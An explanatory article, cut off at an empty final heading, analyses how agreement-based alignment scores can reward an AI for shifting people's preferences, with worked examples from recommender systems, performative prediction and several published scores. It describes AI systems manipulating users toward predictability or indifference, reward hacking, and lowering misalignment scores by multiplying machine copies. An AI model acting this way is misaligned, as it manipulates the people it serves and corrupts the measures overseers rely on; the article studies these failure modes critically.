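# Alignment scores based on agreement, and how they can reward changing people instead of the AI system

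## Two ways to raise an agreement score

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people want. A natural way to measure progress is to find out what people want or judge better, find out what the system aims at or answers, and report how well the two match. But people's views also change, and an AI system that talks with people or chooses what they read can cause the change. A better match may therefore mean that the system has come to serve people better, or that people's views have moved toward the system's aims or answers.

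A preference is what a person wants or judges better, as shown by their choices, ratings or answers. A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its action in each situation. A reward function gives a number to each outcome or action, and training adjusts the policy to make the total as large as possible. A recommender system picks the posts, videos or products that a platform shows to each user. Social media companies train theirs to maximise clicks or other engagement, according to the computer scientist Stuart Russell's *Written Testimony* to the US Senate (2023). A language model predicts the next word in a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are language models that developers have trained further, partly on people's rankings of the models' answers.

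Preferences are less settled than that definition suggests. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of research on this in psychology and economics. People hold passing wants, practical goals, commitments and broad values at once, and these can conflict. The wording of a question can also change which option people prefer. For example, more people favour a medical treatment when a researcher describes its results as survival rates rather than death rates, though the odds are identical.

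### Six out of ten

An agreement score is any number that rises as the measured goals, preferences or judgements of people and an AI system become closer or more compatible. Suppose a person and an assistant answer the same ten yes-or-no questions and agree on six, for a score of 6. The score rises to 9 if either the assistant or the person changes three of the four answers on which they differ.

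The number 9 carries no trace of who moved. The score counts matching pairs, so swapping the person's column of answers with the assistant's leaves it the same, which is what mathematicians mean by calling a measure symmetric. Recovering the history takes an extra record, the person's first answers. The assistant's final answers match those on nine questions if the assistant moved, and still on only six if the person did. (Whether the person was right to move is another matter. If the three questions were arithmetic and the assistant had them correct, everyone should be pleased.)

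Researchers who study performative prediction, meaning predictions that alter the thing they predict, have an equation for the same split. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, take a current model φ and a new model θ. They write D(φ) and D(θ) for the data that people generate while each model is in use, and divide the new model's error after release like this:

$$\text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta)) = \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\phi)) + \big[\text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta)) - \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\phi))\big]$$

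The term before the plus sign is the new model's error on people as they already are, and reducing it is ordinary learning. The bracket is the change in error that comes from people responding to the new model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call making it negative "steering". In the ten-question example, the error is the number of disagreements, which starts at 4. If the assistant corrects three answers and the person changes none, the learning term falls to 1 and the bracket is 0, for a total of 1. If the assistant keeps its answers but argues for them well enough that the person changes three to match, the learning term stays at 4 and the bracket is −3, which also gives a total of 1.

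Both routes earn the same credit, so the choice between them depends only on the penalty each carries. Changing the assistant's answers sometimes carries almost no penalty, because it can repeat whatever the person thinks. But the system often can't change freely. An assistant may have to follow its company's rules or stick to the facts, and a feed can show only the videos it has. Suppose each change to the assistant's answers loses 3 points elsewhere in its reward, while each change to the person's answers takes persuasion equivalent to losing 1 point. If reaching a score of 9 takes three changes, the penalty is 9 points for changing the assistant and 3 for persuading the person, so an optimiser that takes these penalties into account will use persuasion. If the penalties were reversed, it would change the assistant instead.

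Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also show why a developer might not notice. Most companies deal with changing users by retraining on fresh data. For well-behaved error measures, and if people respond weakly enough to changes in the model, repeated retraining settles at a point where the model performs best on the data its own use produced. They compare such points to echo chambers, since the data contain no evidence against the model. A policy that accounts for its effect on people can always match the error at such a point, and can often beat it. Steering people therefore never worsens the score, provided the optimiser can find the best policy.

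### Reading a score and training on it

An agreement score creates an incentive to raise it when developers train a system on the score or use it to choose between versions, for instance by testing twenty and releasing the one that scores highest. If a laboratory only computes the score once a year and bases no decisions on it, there is no such incentive, though people may still drift toward the assistant's views and the score may still mislead its readers.

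The general problem is called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who raised it in a 1975 article on monetary policy. It is usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews a mathematical account in which the damage depends on how common very large gaps between the measure and the true goal are, relative to very large values of the goal itself. As such gaps become more common, optimising hard for the measure becomes useless and eventually harmful, because the candidates with the top scores are increasingly the ones with the largest gaps. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites supporting experiments by Gao and colleagues, in which stronger optimisation of a stand-in reward first raised and then lowered performance on the gold standard.

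Agreement scores differ from the usual case of Goodhart's law, in which the measure was a flawed proxy from the start. Even if the questionnaire captured the person's preferences perfectly, before and after, the problem would remain because the preferences themselves have changed. Kanwal and Tran object that much of the alignment literature leaves this out by treating preferences as stable targets that exist independently of the system.

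*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a small test of whether selection alone brings out such behaviour. A program had to predict two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the best guess was zero for both. Guessing above 0.5 for one of them was a bad guess, but it removed the randomness from the other at the next step and made later predictions easier. Programs that learned in the ordinary way did not use this trick. Krueger and colleagues then trained a population of learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. In large populations, the learners often started using the trick, although the error measure was the same as before. In a second test, which had no such selection, a simple algorithm that was supposed to maximise only immediate reward still settled in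 three of five runs on an action that was rewarded only later.

In these toy experiments, Krueger and colleagues deliberately gave the system a way to change its surroundings. The experiments show that a developer can leave the score alone, change only the training procedure, and get a system that improves its results by changing its surroundings. They do not measure how strong the effect is when the surroundings are people.

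A diagram can also help check for this incentive. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) represents a decision problem as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. A system can have an incentive to control something only if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to its score. In the paper's example, posts influence a user's opinion, the opinion influences clicks, and clicks are the score. An agreement score is calculated from the person's answers, so the arrow from the answers to the score is always there. The path is complete if the system's actions can influence those answers.

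### Russell's feeds and Armstrong's yes-men

The best-known version of the argument is from Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019). A feed designed to maximise clicks can find what a user likes or, Russell argues, change the user into someone whose clicks are easier to predict. People with extreme views may be more predictable, so a feed could push its users toward the extremes even if it was not designed with any political aim. The feed has no opinions for users to agree with, but its predictions play the same role, since they become more accurate when users change to fit them.

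Russell's essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* states flatly that such algorithms will learn to manipulate people. Russell is more careful in the Senate testimony, which bases the claim on theory and simulations, including Carroll, Dragan and colleagues' *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). There, Russell complains that the platforms' secrecy rules out large-scale experiments, and bases the link between extremism and predictability on common sense. The claim about manipulation is open to doubt, because changing a person's tastes is slow and uncertain and could yield few clicks compared with serving existing tastes. A user who discovers a new channel and keeps watching it may also have gained information without changing preferences.

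In a forum post, AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong made a more general form of the argument, which doesn't depend on a feed or clicks. If a machine is told to satisfy human preferences and is able to change them, changing them becomes part of its task. Armstrong models the mistake as a reward for achieving whichever goal the person endorses. The machine then does best if the person endorses the goal on which it can score highest.

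Suppose someone is wavering between a better garden and a tidier house. The machine can earn 5 points on the garden and 9 on the house, so it gains by encouraging the person to choose the house. If the garden's points were doubled to 10, it would gain by encouraging them to choose the garden instead, even though neither wish has changed. If the machine had no influence over the choice, the doubling would not change what it did.

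Armstrong hoped to turn this into a test, since in an honest process a person's final values should not depend sensitively on such details of the machine's reward. According to the post, the test fails because a machine might turn the person into a yes-man who agrees to anything it suggests. This would score well under many different rewards, so varying the reward would not reveal the manipulation. In the ten-question example, the yes-man scores 10 with every assistant.

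Russell's own proposal for safe AI also has this problem. Its machines would have satisfying human preferences as their only objective, while remaining uncertain what those preferences are. They could therefore have an incentive to make preferences easier to satisfy, and Russell's essay lists preventing this as an open problem. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) starts from the same problem and compares eight possible objectives.

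### Sour grapes

Philosophers found the same weakness much earlier in the kind of utilitarianism that judges a society by how far it satisfies people's wants. A person who wants ten things and has six can become fully satisfied by getting the other four or by no longer wanting them.

Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), builds the case on the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. A utilitarian sees no loss in keeping the grapes from the fox, since he does not want them. But he stopped wanting them because he was sure he could not have them, so his preference is a poor justification for keeping them from him. Elster calls such preferences adaptive, and his 1982 essay, also titled "Sour Grapes", directs the objection at every variety of utilitarianism. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that the process he has in mind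 is unconscious and relieves the discomfort of wanting what one cannot get. Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* summarizes Elster's objection as the claim that such preferences are not autonomous.

Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum made a related criticism about people living in deprivation, Nussbaum in works such as *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001). *Sen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance*, a study of young people who had turned down higher education, says that, unlike Elster, Sen and Nussbaum worry less about the fox's excuses than about self-abnegation, in which people learn to ask for little. Elster, Sen and Nussbaum all conclude that people's own reports of satisfaction can mislead when hardship has shaped the standard they judge by.

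The AI case closely resembles the fable, but it is worse. Nobody in the fable benefits from the fox's change of mind, whereas a system that developers train on satisfaction or agreement gets more reward when people come to want less. Training then strengthens whatever behaviour made them want less.

Still, an adapted preference is not necessarily bad. *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many are fully rational, and proposes using the person's own appraisal of a preference to tell whether it is good or bad. Someone who gives up on a singing career and comes to love teaching may have nothing to regret. Similarly, Krueger and colleagues would not want an AI system to block changes that come from good arguments or evidence. A shift in someone's preferences is therefore a reason to look into what caused it, which an agreement score does not show.

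### Four questions for every case

Whether a particular score rewards changing people depends on facts about the system, the people and the training. Four questions sort them out.

1. Can the system shift people? An answer that nobody sees changes nobody. Where people do see it, the test is a comparison with a baseline, the preferences they would have had without the system; in experiments a control group usually stands in for it. Without one, a change that was coming anyway looks like influence.

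2. Does the shift run toward the system? Influence can also push people away from it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the example of a traffic service that forecasts an empty road: drivers switch to that road and fill it, and the forecast fails. A video that a feed predicts a user will like, and so displays prominently, gets more clicks for that reason, and the forecast comes true.

3. Does optimisation find the shift unprompted? A researcher who instructs a chatbot to persuade people learns whether it can, which is the business of question 1. Krueger and colleagues separate an incentive that is present, because the behaviour would raise the score, from one that a learner actually pursues. A system may miss a profitable trick because it lacks the ability or the data, or because its training looks only at immediate results.

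4. Would the score count the shift as a gain? That depends on whose answers go into it, and from when. A score that uses the person's latest answers rises when the person gives way. One that holds the system to the person's first answers does not.

A score rewards changing people only if the answer to all four questions is yes, so an experiment that answers one of them still leaves three to answer.

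## A score for goal conflict between people and machines

The ten-question example has only two parties, and every disagreement counts the same. A shopping app involves at least three: the customer, the company, and the software that recommends products. Their aims may clash badly over one purchase and hardly at all over another. *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) proposed a score for situations like this.

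The idea comes from research on public controversy. In *Is Climate Change Controversial?*, Dori-Hacohen, Jang and Allan (2017) defined the "contention" of a topic as the chance that two people chosen at random from a population hold conflicting positions on it. They applied this measure to opinion polls, votes and tweets on subjects including Brexit and a photograph of a dress that some people saw as black and blue and others as white and gold. The result depends on which population the researcher picks, so a topic can be contentious among American adults and nearly settled among American scientists. A person with no position is counted as conflicting with nobody. These choices are sensible for describing a controversy, and the researchers were not trying to lower the score.

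Kierans and colleagues, who include Dori-Hacohen, replaced positions with goals and let AI systems count as members of the population.

### How the score works

An agent is a person, an AI system or an organisation. A problem area is a subject on which agents may have goals, such as buying groceries, and each agent has at most one goal per area. Every pair of goals has a conflict value *c*, from 0 if the goals are fully compatible to 1 if they are mutually exclusive. Every agent also has a weight *w* for each area, from 0 to 1, which measures how much the agent cares about that area.

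If all the weights are 1, the score for a problem area is the chance that two agents drawn at random have incompatible goals. With weights, the formula for a set of agents A is:

$$\text{misalignment} = \frac{\sum_{a_1 \neq a_2} c(g_{a_1}, g_{a_2}) \cdot \sqrt{w_{a_1} w_{a_2}}}{|A|\,(|A|-1)}$$

Here *g* is an agent's goal and |A| is the number of agents. The sum covers every pair of different agents in both orders, and the denominator is the number of such ordered pairs. The score is therefore an average over pairs of how much their goals conflict, scaled down when the agents care less. (The paper still calls it a probability, which is only loosely true once weights come in.)

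The square root is the geometric mean of the two weights. Kierans and colleagues say in an appendix that they chose it partly to reduce the effect of an area that one agent cares about a lot and the other very little. If either weight is 0, the pair adds nothing to the score, however large the other weight is.

A misalignment score of 0 means no conflict, and subtracting the score from 1 gives an agreement score. The maximum score depends on the number of goals. If a large population divides evenly among *k* mutually exclusive goals, the score approaches (*k* − 1)/*k*, which is 0.5 for two goals and 0.75 for four. The overall score for several problem areas is the unweighted average of their scores.

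Kierans and colleagues designed the score to show with whom an AI system is aligned, and on what, instead of treating alignment as a single property that a system has or lacks. In a 2024 version of the paper, they point out that Facebook's algorithms may suit its shareholders, and even foreign propagandists, while working against other users. The score can represent such cases, as well as what they call "strange bedfellows", two agents who are close in one area and far apart in another. In simulations with up to 1,000 agents, the score rose, as it should, when the researchers added competing goals or made the conflicts more severe.

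An appendix to the paper suggests that the score could help design training methods that balance the preferences of several groups, and that policymakers could require new frontier models to reach certain alignment scores. Either use would make the score a target, so it matters what can lower it besides changing the AI system.

### The shopping case

The paper's main worked example involves a customer, a large retailer and the retailer's recommender system. When the customer orders groceries for collection, the recommender saves time by suggesting familiar items, and everyone is fairly content. Late one night, the same customer buys a pile of clearance holiday goods that the recommender suggested, regrets it, and returns them for a refund.

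For household goods, the customer's goal is to avoid impulse buying, the retailer's is to move inventory, and the recommender's is to maximise the value of the basket at checkout. Kierans and colleagues give them weights of 0.6, 0.7 and 1.0. The numbers are illustrative, not measurements of real shoppers. Each pair contributes its conflict value times the square root of its two weights multiplied together:

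| Pair | Conflict value | Weights | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer and retailer | 0.5 | 0.6 and 0.7 | 0.324 |
| Customer and recommender | 0.9 | 0.6 and 1.0 | 0.697 |
| Retailer and recommender | 0.3 | 0.7 and 1.0 | 0.251 |

The contributions add up to 1.272, and dividing by the three pairs gives 0.42. The formula counts each pair twice in both the numerator and the denominator, so the result is the same. For groceries, every conflict value is 0.1 and the score is 0.09. The average of the two areas is 0.26.

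The household score is useful for diagnosis because it shows a problem that the grocery score would hide, and the table shows where most of that problem lies. The table also shows that the recommender does not fully serve even the retailer. It maximises checkout totals and ignores refunds, so it can do well on its own measure while costing the company money. Kierans and colleagues class this as reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without achieving what the designer wanted.

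### Three ways to lower it

In the 2024 version, Kierans and colleagues suggest giving the recommender a better target, possibly one that explicitly models conflict with the customer. Suppose the retailer followed this suggestion in the most direct way, by training the recommender to reduce the household score itself. The calculations below use the paper's weights and conflict values but are not among its results.

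The retailer's engineers could give the recommender the customer's goal, so that it helps people avoid impulse buying. Its conflict with the customer falls from 0.9 to 0. Its conflict with the retailer rises from 0.3 to 0.5, because that is how far the customer's goal conflicts with the retailer's. If the weights stay the same, the score is:

$$\frac{0.5\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.7} + 0 + 0.5\sqrt{0.7 \times 1.0}}{3} = \frac{0.324 + 0 + 0.418}{3} = 0.25$$

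Or the customer could adopt the recommender's goal. Taken literally, this is someone who wants to spend as much as possible at checkout, but a customer who has come to enjoy buying whatever the app suggests is close enough. The conflict between customer and recommender again falls to 0, and the customer's conflict with the retailer falls from 0.5 to 0.3:

$$\frac{0.3\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.7} + 0 + 0.3\sqrt{0.7 \times 1.0}}{3} = \frac{0.194 + 0 + 0.251}{3} = 0.15$$

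The customer could also simply stop caring. The goal of avoiding impulse purchases is still there, but its weight falls from 0.6 to 0, and both pairs that include the customer drop out:

$$\frac{0 + 0 + 0.3\sqrt{0.7 \times 1.0}}{3} = \frac{0.251}{3} = 0.08$$

The best of the three results comes from a customer who has given up, even though the recommender is as pushy as before and the boxes still arrive. The only remaining conflict is between the company and its own software. The customer is like Elster's fox, who had to decide that the grapes were sour, except that the customer only has to lose interest.

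The rule behind this result made sense in the study of controversies, where people with no position aren't part of the dispute. It works less well as a target, because the system under evaluation may have caused people's indifference.

Kierans and colleagues noticed a related effect when the machine's goals change. The 2024 version scores a self-driving car against a pedestrian, who cares a great deal about not being hit and much less about the car's other traffic offences. The car could reduce its misalignment with the pedestrian by putting less weight on avoiding other vehicles and obeying traffic rules, which would probably cause more accidents. They reply that the score is accurate for those two agents, and that the harm falls on people the calculation leaves out, such as passengers and other drivers. That reply is fair for the car, but it doesn't cover the indifferent customer, who is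 in the calculation from the start but whose earlier wishes are no longer part of it.

### Why changing the customer scores better

Giving the recommender the customer's goal removes the largest conflict in the table, and so does giving the customer the recommender's goal. In both cases, the only conflict left is between the shared goal and the retailer's. That conflict is 0.5 if the shared goal is the customer's and 0.3 if it is the recommender's, so the ratio of the two scores is five to three whatever the weights are.

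The customer was the outlier. If the retailer's goal had been closer to the customer's than to the recommender's, with the values 0.5 and 0.3 swapped, changing the recommender would have given a score of 0.15 and changing the customer 0.25. The formula gives the better score for changing whichever party is furthest from the rest, whether that is a person or a machine. In commerce that will often be the customer, since, as Kierans and colleagues say, a retailer most likely builds its recommender to suit its own interests.

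By the same arithmetic, the retailer's score can get worse when its managers come to agree with the customer. Suppose they decide that the customer is right and adopt the goal of avoiding impulse purchases, but don't change the software. Their conflict with the customer disappears, but their conflict with the recommender rises from 0.3 to 0.9. The score worsens from 0.42 to 0.48, even though two of the three parties now agree completely. If the managers then change the software too, the score falls to 0, but a process that accepts only changes that improve the score would never take the first step.

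Without the retailer, the customer and the recommender have a score of 0.9 × √0.6, or about 0.70. The score falls to 0 if either adopts the other's goal. The choice between changing the customer and changing the recommender then depends on which is easier, as in the ten-question example.

None of this shows that a recommender can change what customers want. In the paper's story, the late-night shopper felt guilty after buying the goods, which suggests that the shopper still wanted to avoid impulse purchases. Whether the score would reflect that depends on how goals are measured, and Kierans and colleagues leave open how to learn them. A survey the next morning would probably show that the shopper still had the old goal. An analyst who inferred goals from purchases might instead conclude that the shopper now shared the recommender's goal, and would then report an improvement.

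The calculations therefore answer only the last of the four questions, by showing that the score would count a shift toward the system as a gain.

### Outnumbering people

The score can also fall when nobody changes at all. Suppose that people and AI systems have mutually exclusive goals, that everyone in each group agrees with the rest of the group, and that all weights are 1. With 500 people and 500 AI systems, the chance that two randomly drawn agents conflict is:

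$$\frac{2 \times 500 \times 500}{1000 \times 999} \approx 0.50$$

With 100 people and 900 AI systems it is:

$$\frac{2 \times 100 \times 900}{1000 \times 999} \approx 0.18$$

Every person in the second population still disagrees with every machine. The score is lower because most randomly drawn pairs are now two machines, which agree with each other. An operator who started with 500 people and 500 machines could get the same 0.18 by running 4,000 more copies of the same system, which is far easier than persuading anyone.

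The driving simulation in the 2025 paper has this property too. It has 1,000 agents, each a pedestrian or an autonomous vehicle, and varies the proportions. Misalignment is highest when the two groups are equal in size, falls as either group's share grows, and would be 0 if there were no pedestrians.

This follows from an assumption that Kierans and colleagues state explicitly, that every agent is equally likely to be drawn. The assumption suits the study of human populations, where each person's opinion ought to count once, but the same isn't true of each copy of a program. One remedy is to draw one person and one AI system each time, instead of any two agents. In the example, that score would be 1 in both populations, and extra copies would not change it. But it would leave out conflicts among people, and measuring those together with the machines' conflicts was much of the point.

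Averaging over problem areas can dilute the score in a similar way. If an analyst split groceries into bread, vegetables and dairy, with the same weights and conflict values for each, the overall shopping score would fall from 0.26 to 0.17, even though nobody's experience of the shop had changed. Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that how to define problem areas precisely is still unresolved.

### Scoring against the customer's first goals

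In the ten-question example, the person's first answers were enough to show who had moved. The same record works here. Keep the customer's original goal and original weight of 0.6 in the formula, whatever the customer says later, and let the recommender's entries change as before:

| Change | Score with current goals | Score with the customer's initial goal and weight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 | 0.42 |
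| Recommender adopts the customer's goal | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Customer adopts the recommender's goal | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| Customer stops caring | 0.08 | 0.42 |

The full gain from changing the recommender remains, but both gains from changing the customer are gone. A recommender trained on the right-hand column would get no reward for wearing the customer down. Both columns use the same formula, so the incentive to do so came from the choice of data.

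This doesn't fix the trick with copies, which still lowers the score without changing anyone's goals. It also doesn't put the customer in charge, because the retailer's conflicts still count. If the recommender adopted the retailer's goal, the score would be 0.24, slightly better than the 0.25 for adopting the customer's. Holding a system to people's earlier preferences can also lock them into values that no longer suit their circumstances, as Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) warn in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*.

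Kierans and colleagues see part of the problem, though they do not propose the right-hand column. In an appendix on their assumptions, they concede that the model is a static snapshot and that representing persuasion may require additional goals about which goals an agent holds. For example, a customer might have the goal of avoiding impulse purchases and also the goal of deciding for themselves what to want.

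The paper doesn't work out how such a goal would affect the score, but we can make a rough estimate from its numbers. We can add a problem area for control over one's own wants, in which the customer has a weight of 0.6, as for household goods, and the retailer has no goal. We assume that the recommender has a goal in this area only if it persuades the customer, and that this goal has a weight of 1.0 and a conflict value of 1. Persuasion then adds √0.6/3, or about 0.26, in the new area and lowers the household score by 0.28, a net reduction of only about 0.02. Giving the recommender the customer's goal lowers the household score by 0.18 and adds nothing in the new area, so it is now much the better option. It remains better as long as the customer's weight in the new area is above roughly 0.09.

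That result is encouraging for such a small addition, but it depends on two things that a snapshot can't provide. Someone has to detect the persuasion and enter it as a goal, because a system trained on checkout totals has no such goal written down. The customer's wish to decide for themselves also has to survive the persuasion. If that wish fades along with the wish to avoid impulse purchases, the conflict in the new area disappears too, and the better score again comes from changing the customer.

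## Scores that reward mutual adaptation

In the shopping case, the score improved when the customer changed, which looked like a flaw. But some researchers think people should change too, and include this in what alignment means. Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, reviewed 411 papers and concluded that research often treats alignment as a one-way process, in which developers fit AI systems to fixed human goals. They add a second direction, "aligning humans to AI", by which they mean helping people to understand, criticise, work with and adapt to AI. Someone who learns to catch a chatbot's mistakes is becoming more aligned to AI in this sense.

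One argument for mutual adaptation is that a person who learns what background an assistant needs will get better answers from it, even if the assistant stays the same. Developers can't solve every problem in advance, because some appear only in use. Shen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which AI explanations that developers considered effective didn't help people find the AI's errors in practice.

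Teams also work better when their members can predict each other. In *Co-Alignment*, Li and Song (2025) argue, for example, that a chess grandmaster and a modern engine play best as a pair when each learns from the other's strengths, and worse when the grandmaster only plays the engine's moves.

People's preferences can be mistaken, too. When the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, experts dismissed some of its moves as errors but later recognised them as innovations. A score for agreement between the program and the experts would rightly have risen as the experts changed their minds. Li and Song object that the usual way of training chatbots assumes human preferences are close to the best available target.

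People will change even if no one plans for it. Shen and colleagues cite research in which AI writing assistants changed how people saw their writing and how they wrote, which created new requirements for the next assistants. An assistant fitted to what writers wanted before they had used one might suit them badly afterwards.

These are good arguments, and a score should not penalise every change in people. But a score that rewards mutual adaptation has to distinguish the Go player's change of mind from that of the customer who was worn down.

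### The Bidirectional Alignment Score

Li and Song built such a score and tested it on a navigation game. An AI system tries to reach a goal square on an eight-by-eight grid, with obstacles on 20 to 30% of the squares. It sees only the three-by-three block around it. Its partner, who plays the human, sees the whole map and sends short messages, such as a compass direction or a number of steps. The pair earns 50 points for reaching the goal, and loses 1 point for each step, 5 for each collision and 0.05 for each symbol in a message.

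The Bidirectional Alignment Score is the plain average of five parts:

| Part | What it measures | How a change in the human alone can raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual predictability | How well trained models can predict each partner's behaviour | The human behaves more predictably |
| Bidirectional steerability | How strongly success responds to small changes in the messaging code | The human follows messages more closely |
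| Representational compatibility | How well the partners' internal pictures of the situation match | The human comes to picture the situation as the AI does |
| Shift-robust safety | Success on unfamiliar maps, minus collisions and misplaced confidence | The human gives better directions on unfamiliar maps |
| Cognitive offloading efficiency | Savings in steps and message length, compared with a baseline system | The human gives shorter or better directions |

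All five parts can therefore rise when only the human changes. This is mostly harmless for safety and efficiency, which rise when the pair does its job better. The other three can rise without any such improvement. For example, a person who always agrees is easy to predict, and a partner who follows every message makes the pair more steerable than one who notices a garbled message and ignores it.

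The formula for mutual predictability shows how much this could matter:

$$\text{MP} = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{error in predicting the human} + \text{error in predicting the AI})$$

Li and Song scale both prediction errors against random guessing. Suppose the error in predicting the human falls from a hypothetical 0.6 to 0 because the human becomes perfectly predictable. Mutual predictability then rises by 0.3, and the overall score rises by a fifth of that, or 6 percentage points.

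In the experiment, the pair in which both sides adapted reached the goal in 85.5% of games, compared with 70.3% for a baseline in which only the AI adapted. The alignment score was 68.9% when both adapted and 56.5% for the baseline, a gap of 12.4 percentage points. The hypothetical change in predictability would account for about half of a gap that size.

The "human" in these games was a neural network. Li and Song programmed it to make some errors when receiving or sending symbols and to update its messaging code occasionally, as a person might. The training procedure adjusted this network directly, alongside the AI's, which nobody can do to a person. The results therefore don't show whether an AI system can change people, or whether it would learn to do so unprompted.

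They also don't show how much the human side's adaptation contributed. The baseline had a human that never changed, but it also lacked the learned messaging code, a network that translated between the partners' internal representations, and an "instructor" that sent the human guidance. The absence of any of these could account for some of the difference.

Another set of results makes the headline figures harder to trust. Li and Song tested fifteen variants of their system, apparently under the same conditions, and the variants reached the goal in only 3 to 16% of games. Li and Song don't explain the drop from 85.5%. Four of the variants have an alignment score of exactly 0.500, which looks more like a default value than a measurement. Among the other eleven, the two variants that reached the goal least often have the highest and lowest alignment scores.

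Even if the numbers were solid, the game leaves out the harder case, in which the person and the AI system want different things, because both networks were trying to earn the same reward. For example, a person might want to go to the library while the AI system steers for a café. If the person gives up and starts giving directions to the café, predictability, steerability and compatibility can all rise. The other two parts depend on which destination counts as success. They give no credit for reaching the café if the goal is still the library, but if the goal is now the café, all five parts can rise even though the person gave up what they wanted.

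### A budget for changing the human

Li and Song do limit how far the human may change. Their limit uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For a policy π and its starting point π₀, it is:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_a \pi(a) \ln \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

For each action *a*, the formula takes the logarithm of the action's new probability divided by its old probability. It then averages these logarithms, weighting each action by how often the new policy takes it. The result is 0 if nothing has changed. If someone used to choose evenly between two options and now picks one of them 60% of the time, the result is about 0.02. If they now pick it 90% of the time, it is about 0.37.

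Training subtracts nothing while the human's divergence stays within a budget τ. Above the budget, the penalty is:

$$\lambda \times (D_{\text{KL}} - \tau)$$

The multiplier λ rises while the human is over budget and falls when the human is back under it. The AI has a similar budget of its own.

This improves on a score that keeps no history, because the starting point π₀ records how the human behaved at first. It should prevent a complete change in the human's behavior. But the budget limits only the amount of change, and change within it is not penalized, whatever it concerns. Moving from even odds to 90% uses 0.37 whether the choice is between two words for "north" or between saving money and spending it.

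Averaging can also hide a large change. Suppose a person who chose one option 90% of the time now chooses it 10% of the time. The divergence is about 1.76. This kind of training usually averages the divergence over situations, so if the reversal happens in only one situation out of a hundred, it adds less than 0.02 to the average. A person could therefore reverse their position on one important question and use less of the budget than someone who changed their wording slightly in every situation.

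A developer who tunes for success also has a reason to loosen the budgets. Among the fifteen variants, the one with loose budgets reached the goal in 16% of games and the one with tight budgets in 6%, though the problems with those runs make this weak evidence. Li and Song acknowledge that their budgets do not settle the ethical question of how much an AI system may influence human thinking. Other proposed limits depend on how a change came about instead of how large it is.

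### Agreement between honest reasoners

A different approach defines alignment as agreement but restricts how the parties may reach it. It builds on a theorem that the economist Robert Aumann published in 1976. Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* explains the theorem using two honest people who reason perfectly about probabilities and start from the same prior, meaning they assign the same probability to every possible state of the world. They then learn different things. If each knows the other's current estimate, knows that the other knows, and so on, their estimates must be equal.

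Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, extends this to any number of people and AI systems, and to several objectives at once. The people and systems do not need to start from the same prior. An objective *f* gives each possible state of the world a value from 0 to 1. Agents *i* and *k* count as aligned on it if:

$$\Pr\big(\,|E_i[f] - E_k[f]| \le \varepsilon\,\big) > 1 - \delta$$

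Here *E* is an agent's expectation of *f*, given everything it knows. For every pair of agents and every objective, the two expectations must be within ε of each other with probability above 1 − δ.

Here is a small invented case. An assistant has drafted an email to a client, and *f* is how good it would be to send it. Only the user knows whether the client is calm or upset. Only the assistant knows whether the price in the draft is current or out of date. Both start by thinking that the four combinations are equally likely, and they agree on what each would be worth:

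| | Price current | Price out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Client calm | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Client upset | 0.6 | 0.0 |

In fact, the client is calm and the price is out of date. The user averages the top row and expects 0.7, while the assistant averages the right-hand column and expects 0.2.

The user speaks first and says 0.7. If the client were upset, the user would have said 0.3, so the assistant infers that the client is calm. It raises its estimate by 0.2, to 0.4, and says so. If the price were current, the assistant would have said 1.0, so the user infers that the price is out of date and lowers their estimate by 0.3, also to 0.4. Each changed their estimate because they learned something from the other's.

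Aaronson describes a property of such conversations that helps to separate evidence from pressure. A rational person's expectation of their own future estimate always equals their present one. Before the assistant answers, the user thinks it equally likely to say 1.0 or 0.4, and these average 0.7, the user's current estimate. Over many such emails, an honest assistant would raise the user's estimate about half the time and lower it about half the time. An assistant that said 1.0 every time would always push it up, and a user who knew this would stop listening. (A steady drift toward the system is not proof of pressure in real life, since people can start out with a consistent error that good evidence corrects.)

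### The price of honest agreement

Nayebi's main theorem says how long such conversations can take. For *N* rational agents and *M* objectives, each with at most *D* possible states of the world, the number of messages needed is at most:

$$T = O\!\left(MN^2D + \frac{M^3N^7}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}\right)$$

The O means the formula leaves out constant factors. In this version, δ is the chance of failure across all objectives together. The first term covers the messages that agents exchange until their beliefs are compatible with a single shared prior. The second covers the conversation after they adopt it, which works like the email example. Halving ε makes the second term four times as large, and doubling the number of agents makes it 128 times as large. The first term grows in proportion to the number of states. The email example has only four states, but a problem that depends on thirty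 yes-or-no facts has about a billion.

This is an upper limit, and a cleverer method might need fewer messages. Nayebi also proves that, in the worst case, any method needs at least about *MN*² log(1/ε) bits of communication, again ignoring constants. He therefore advises aligning AI systems with a small set of values that people can agree on, rather than with every human value. For agents with limited computing power, the guaranteed times become astronomically long.

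### Does it have the same flaw?

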